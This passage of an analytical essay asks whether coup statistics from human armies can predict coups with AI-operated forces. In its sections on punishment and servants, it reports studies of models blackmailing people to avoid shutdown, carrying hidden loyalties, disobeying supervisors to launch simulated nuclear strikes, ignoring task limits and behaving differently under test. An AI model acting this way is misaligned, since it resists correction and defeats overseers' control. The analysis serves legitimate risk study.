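An army may refuse to buy a model that comes with such limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break.

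A supplier's refusal therefore has limited effect if a rival will take the contract. The supplier also might not deal with the army directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defense contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications.

The dispute also shows that a supplier can develop something like an officer's grievance, since the Pentagon's decision threatened Anthropic's income and reputation. Anthropic responded with a lawsuit, as most companies would. The phrase "any lawful purpose" does not specify who decides what is lawful, which is the main issue in a self-coup.

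### Punishment, shutdown and hidden loyalty

The threat of prison or execution is one of the main deterrents to a coup. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is neither motivated by sanctions nor susceptible to them. If so, the cost of failure, C in the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, would have no clear meaning for an AI system acting for itself.

Shutdown may be a partial exception. Kutasov and colleagues describe earlier tests in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The threat of shutdown could then provoke the behavior it was meant to prevent, as General Musharraf's dismissal did in Pakistan. The evidence is weak because the dilemmas were invented and later training nearly eliminated the behavior in Claude.

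A machine with a hidden loyalty would need no motive like these, since it would obey whoever had planted that loyalty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the report that includes this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

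The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. If limited ability is the main protection, it would help little with AI-operated forces, because a system able to run an army would have to be much more capable.

### Perfect servants or unreliable ones?

Davidson and colleagues worry that machines could serve a ruler too loyally, while Veitch expects rulers to lose control of them. He argues that AI is becoming a source of power that law can't classify as legal or illegal, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to it as democracies. He compares this to the way strong states can't keep out a global market crash or pollution from abroad. But a government can shut down a machine without classifying it legally, and can still punish the people who build or command it. Veitch's argument is more convincing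 where a state depends on systems that it can't switch off without disabling itself.

Simulated conflicts give some evidence that machines are unreliable. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 language models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. However, those models are now old, and they were playing a role in a text simulation.

The 2026 evidence fits neither view completely. Mythos 5 pursued its assigned task with great persistence but often ignored the limits set for that task. Both tendencies could help a plotter, who needs machines that complete a coup and disregard reasons to stop. But plotters also need secrecy and good timing, and a machine that improvised could expose them early. A lawful government needs its machines to respect limits, even when the president gives the order.

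Armed robots might behave differently from these models. Narrower software would probably do much of the steering and aiming, perhaps with a language model making the plans, and an army might add its own training and physical locks. The experiments also didn't make a model choose between a president and a court that each claimed lawful authority. Until someone tests the actual systems under those conditions, a cautious ruler has reason to keep some human guards, whose motives would still matter.

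## Can data on human armies predict the behaviour of AI forces?

The coup datasets cover roughly 12,000 country-years, and in all of them AI did none, or almost none, of soldiers' work. A regression can't estimate the effect of something that never varied. It would still produce a risk figure for a country with an AI-operated army, but the figure wouldn't reflect whether humans or AI did the soldiers' work.

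### Outside the range of the data

King and Zeng (2007) use simulated data in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* to illustrate the danger of extrapolation. They fit a straight line and a curve to points that all lie between 1 and 2 on the horizontal axis. The two fit almost equally well and give similar predictions within that range, but they diverge widely farther out. King and Zeng also prove, under very general conditions, that the farther a question lies from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. Ordinary margins of error leave out this uncertainty because they assume the model is correct.

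The same thing could happen with the number of people a plotter needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past plotters needed between 200 and 400 active supporters, and that the yearly risk of a coup was 4 percent where they needed 200 and 2 percent where they needed 400. A straight line fits these figures, and so does a curve on which the risk halves each time the number doubles. For 300 supporters, the line gives 3 percent and the curve gives 2.7 percent, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. For 10 supporters, the line gives 5.9 percent and the curve gives 80 percent.

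King and Zeng say that searching for a better model in such cases is futile without better data, a better theory or a different question. They found that the central conclusion of one influential study of UN peacebuilding depended on comparisons too far from the data to be reliable.

### Officers would react to new rules

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why a reliable correlation can break down when a government changes its policy. The coefficients in an economic model summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so it changes the coefficients.

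One of Lucas's examples was inflation. Output tended to be higher when inflation was higher, and many economic models implied that permanent inflation would keep it high. In Lucas's account, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent, a year of 4 percent inflation raises output by 1 percent. But if the government keeps inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect it and the gain disappears.

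Gassebner and colleagues assume that coup-makers weigh gains and losses the way economists think criminals do, so the coefficients in coup models also reflect those decisions. For example, Leon found that coups are more likely when military spending is low by a country's own standards. The officers in those data could hope to get the money back, either in a later budget or by seizing power. A cut of the same size might provoke a much stronger reaction if it paid for machines to replace the officers, but once they were replaced, few would be left to react.

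Lucas thought this problem seldom affected short-term forecasts. Forecasters keep adjusting their models to correct for recent errors, which works while behaviour changes slowly. Coup forecasters could do the same in the early years of automation. But some changes alter behaviour suddenly, and automating a capital's whole garrison within a few months could be one of them.

Lucas also argued that people's reactions are easier to predict when a government announces clear rules in advance. A published timetable for automation, with guaranteed pensions, would make officers' behaviour easier to forecast than a series of surprise decisions, but it would also tell officers how long they had left to stage a coup.

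### When a result can travel

Researchers often list reasons why a finding might not hold elsewhere, but rarely state what would have to be true for it to hold. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) says that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and tries to make those assumptions explicit.

They start with a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is

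sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same method could adjust the effect of an economic slump on coup risk. Suppose a slump adds 6 percentage points to the yearly risk in poor countries and 1 point in rich ones. If half the countries in the data are poor, the average effect is 3.5 points. If only a tenth of the countries that automate their armies are poor, the average for that group is 1.5 points.

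This calculation assumes that a slump has the same effect in a rich country whether its army is human or AI-operated. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a diagram of causes and effects, marking every point where the two populations might work differently. In the medical example, the only mark is on age. For AI-operated forces there would also be a mark on the coup itself, because whatever turns a slump into a coup might have changed. Reweighting can't correct for that. The effect would have to be estimated from observations of AI-operated forces, and there are none to observe.

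Drawing the causal diagram is still useful because some steps may apply to AI forces even if the whole effect doesn't. Replacing officers with machines would remove the link between an economic slump and angry officers, but probably not the link between a slump and protests that bring armed units into the capital. We still wouldn't know what those units would do there.

In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages and use language skills as a substitute. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with the same skills may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment. Income per head may similarly be a substitute for the number of officers with good careers to lose. An automated army would break that connection, because a very rich country could have hardly any such officers.

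### Six things that would differ

In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) examined more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65 percent mentioned whether their findings might apply elsewhere, but very few had a section on it. Findley and colleagues also warn that data on many countries and years don't guarantee that a finding will apply more widely. They recommend checking six dimensions, set out below for De Bruin's finding that rival armed forces make coups less likely to succeed.

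| Dimension | De Bruin's data | AI-operated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Guards resist because new rulers might demote or disband them | Machines resist if their controllers or their programming make them |
| Setting | States with human armies | States that can build or buy robot armies |
| Treatment | Armed bodies outside military command | Robot forces with separate controllers |
| Outcome | Whether a coup succeeds | The same, but self-coups and takeovers by suppliers matter more |
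| Units | Countries | Countries, and perhaps suppliers that serve several of them |
| Time | 1960–2010 | Unknown |

All six differ between human armies and AI forces, but the mechanism matters most. Findley and colleagues argue that researchers should expect mechanisms to carry over, not exact estimates. They add that many causes work only in combination with others. For example, a rival guard may stop a coup only if its members have jobs they want to keep.

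Even with AI forces, coup-makers would probably be less likely to win if an armed force they don't control were ready to fight them. This claim is safer than De Bruin's estimate because it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. But it is close to common sense, and a government would learn little from it about how many robots to place under a separate command.

### Motive times opportunity

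A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the missing information. The yearly risk of a coup attempt is motive times opportunity. Motive is the chance that, in a given year, someone in a position to lead a coup wants one. Opportunity is the chance that this person then finds an opening worth trying.

| | Poor country | Rich country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human army | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% | 16 |
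| AI forces, motive 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4% | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% | 4 |
| AI forces, motive 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% | 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% | 4 |
| AI forces, motive 0.02, easier coups | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% | 1 |

With human armies, the poor country's coup risk is 16 times the rich country's. If automation made motive the same in both, the ratio would fall to 4, because only the difference in opportunity would remain. The level of risk would then depend on the new figure for motive. Both countries would be much safer if it were 0.02, but at 0.50 both would be in more danger, and the rich country's risk would be five times what it was. We can't learn from coup data which figure is closer to the truth, because everyone in the data who wanted a coup also needed human followers.

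In the last row, automation also changes opportunity. If automation made an opportunity for a coup almost certain in both countries, the poor country's risk would fall from 8 to 1.8 percent and the rich country's would more than triple, making a ranking based on human armies useless.

Even the ratio of 4 depends on how we divide each country's risk between motive and opportunity. We observe only the products, 8 percent and 0.5 percent. Those would be the same if motive were 0.80 in the poor country and 0.05 in the rich one, and opportunity were 0.10 in both. Equalizing motive would then make the two countries equally risky.

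Researchers cannot easily separate disposition from opportunity. In a study published by LSE, students conclude that the strongest predictors of coups capture both at once. Baker and colleagues separate the two in their 2026 model, but only by assuming that coup-proofing does not affect what plotters would gain from a coup.

Multiplying two fixed numbers also leaves out Finer's point that people may start to want a coup once they realize nobody can stop them. If he was right, motive is unlikely to be as low as 0.02 when opportunity is as high as 0.90.

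### Did the predictors survive the end of the Cold War?

The data contain one sudden change that affected almost every country. A forecast of coup attempts for 2002 to 2019 based on the Cold War rate in the Colpus dataset would have been almost four times the actual number.

Baker and colleagues find that changes in income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime explain only part of the long decline in coup risk. They estimate that a country with a risk of 8 percent a year would face about 3.4 percent thirty years later even if none of those conditions changed. Some of their checks allow the overall level of risk to differ by decade, but these checks don't test whether each predictor's effect stayed the same.

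Some effects clearly changed over time. Goemans and Marinov found a link between Western aid and elections after coups, but it appeared only after 1990, so a study limited to 1960 to 1990 would have missed it. The 2024 random forest also suggests that economic weakness became less important relative to political instability.

The kinds of countries at risk have changed less. Most of the countries that had coups from 2020 to 2022 were poor and had a recent history of coups, as in earlier decades. This suggests that models can rank countries by risk more reliably than they can estimate the level of risk. A stricter test would be to fit a model to data up to 1989 and compare its forecasts with the coups of the next two decades.

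Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings go out of date faster when their subject is changing quickly, and gives the internet's growing role in politics as an example. The end of the Cold War changed which governments had foreign protectors and what coup-makers could expect from abroad, but plotters still needed soldiers. A predictor that stayed reliable after 1991 has therefore passed a real test, though automation would be a harder one.

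### Foreign guards, mercenaries and conscripts

Foreign guards resemble machines in at least one respect, in that they have few ties to the local population. In August 1792, hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending the Tuileries Palace in Paris against a revolutionary crowd, although King Louis XVI had already left it. The Russian troops who helped defeat Niger's mutiny in 2026 were also outsiders to the mutineers' dispute.

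But foreign guards can develop interests of their own. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved foreigners, known as Mamluks, and trained them as soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the new sultan, and they then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. They knew one another, resented the sultan's favorites and had careers to protect. Machines would need some shared goal or flaw to act together like this. Foreign guards may also answer to their home government, which would make them more like machines that a supplier can access remotely than machines that obey only the local ruler.

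Mercenaries are closer to a force that serves its controller whatever the law says. The French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the president of the Comoros in 1978 with about 50 men, then helped run the next president's guard until that president was shot dead in 1989. A ruler who relies on mercenaries has to keep paying them and risks being outbid. Nobody could bribe a machine that has no use for money, but someone could steal control of it. A single software flaw might let an attacker take over a thousand machines at once, whereas mercenaries have to be won over in person.

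Conscripts may be a poor match for AI forces. Like machines, they do not choose to serve, but they come from the general population and will return to it. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. A regiment of the Foreign Legion, which recruits mostly foreigners, led the seizure. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the army by radio, and many conscripts who heard him refused to follow the generals. The revolt collapsed within days.

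The contrast in Algiers fits the idea that soldiers with fewer ties to the public are more willing to follow their commanders into a coup. But the legionnaires were also elite volunteers who were strongly attached to their officers, so their foreignness may not be why they joined the coup.

Researchers could learn more by comparing many forces, some made up of conscripts and others of foreigners. If protests increased coup risk only where conscripts guarded the capital, the cause would probably be soldiers' sympathy for the crowd, and the effect would probably disappear with AI forces. If protests had the same effect with both kinds of guard, there would be more reason to expect it with AI forces too.

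### Should anyone use the data?

The best argument for using the data is that automation will probably be gradual. For years, most armies will consist of human soldiers with some machines, so they will resemble the armies that researchers have studied. People will also decide whether to buy the machines and who commands them. It would be foolish to ignore a country's record of three coups in twenty years just because a tenth of its army is now robotic.

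A government considering robot guards has to judge the danger even if it rejects the data. Without statistics, it would probably rely on a few famous coups, which also involved human soldiers and are a less representative sample.

One argument against using data on human armies to predict the behaviour of AI forces is that every coup-maker in the data needed other people. This need may be the most important limit on coups, but no regression can measure its importance, because it applied in every country and every year. Similarly, a researcher who studied fires only in rooms full of air would find that matches and dry wood predict fires but oxygen doesn't. The coefficients on income or coup history could be accurate for every army so far and still not help predict coups that don't require other people.

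Arguing from mechanism is also circular. To know that a predictor will work the same way with AI-operated forces, we would have to know how coups with such forces happen, and then we would hardly need the human data.

The error could also be largest for rich countries, which have the lowest predicted risk and can best afford to automate their militaries.

The first argument is stronger for partly automated armies, and the second is stronger for AI-operated ones. Coup statistics are a reasonable way to rank countries by risk while human soldiers still guard the capital and could refuse an order. After that, an estimate of coup risk such as 0.5 percent a year would have no sound basis. When this happens depends more on whether a coup could succeed without those soldiers than on the number of robots.

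### Evidence that could help

Governments could stage exercises in which somebody gives a robot unit an unlawful order, such as closing a legislature, and observers record what the machines, commanders and technicians do. This would test the whole chain of command, not just the software. If the unit refused in each of 300 trials, its true rate of obedience could still be about 1 percent, even if the trials were independent. They probably would not be, because copies of the same software tend to respond alike. A real plotter would also search for wording that gets the order obeyed, and AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

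Simulations are cheaper than staged exercises and can cover situations too dangerous to stage. Researchers could vary the number of controllers, the rules for disputed orders and the share of machines that a plotter has corrupted, to find out which designs fail under many different assumptions. But a simulation can't show how likely a general is to attempt a coup. If its designers assume that one general in fifty would, the results will reflect that assumption.

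Records of real incidents would avoid this problem. Useful records would include cases in which a machine obeyed someone without authority, a software update changed whose orders it followed, or a technician blocked a suspicious command. They would also need to count ordinary operations, so that researchers could calculate how often such incidents happen. Armies have strong reasons to keep these records secret, so independent inspectors might need access to them.

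Partly automated forces will eventually provide the most direct evidence, but coups are too rare for it to come quickly. If 20 rich countries automated part of their armies and each had a 0.5 percent risk of a coup attempt per year, we would expect one attempt in ten years. If automation doubled the risk, we would expect two, and there would still be about a 14 percent chance of seeing none. It would therefore take decades of counting coups to tell whether automation had doubled the risk.

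Researchers could start recording the missing variables now, including how much of the capital's guard is automated, how many people must approve an armed deployment and who can change the software. Findley and colleagues recommend stating in advance what would count against a claim that a finding applies elsewhere. For example, if grievances over pay cause mutinies only among soldiers whom machines replace, pay disputes should lead to fewer mutinies as units automate. That prediction would be wrong if mutinies stayed just as common, or if the remaining technicians began using their access to the machines to press their demands.
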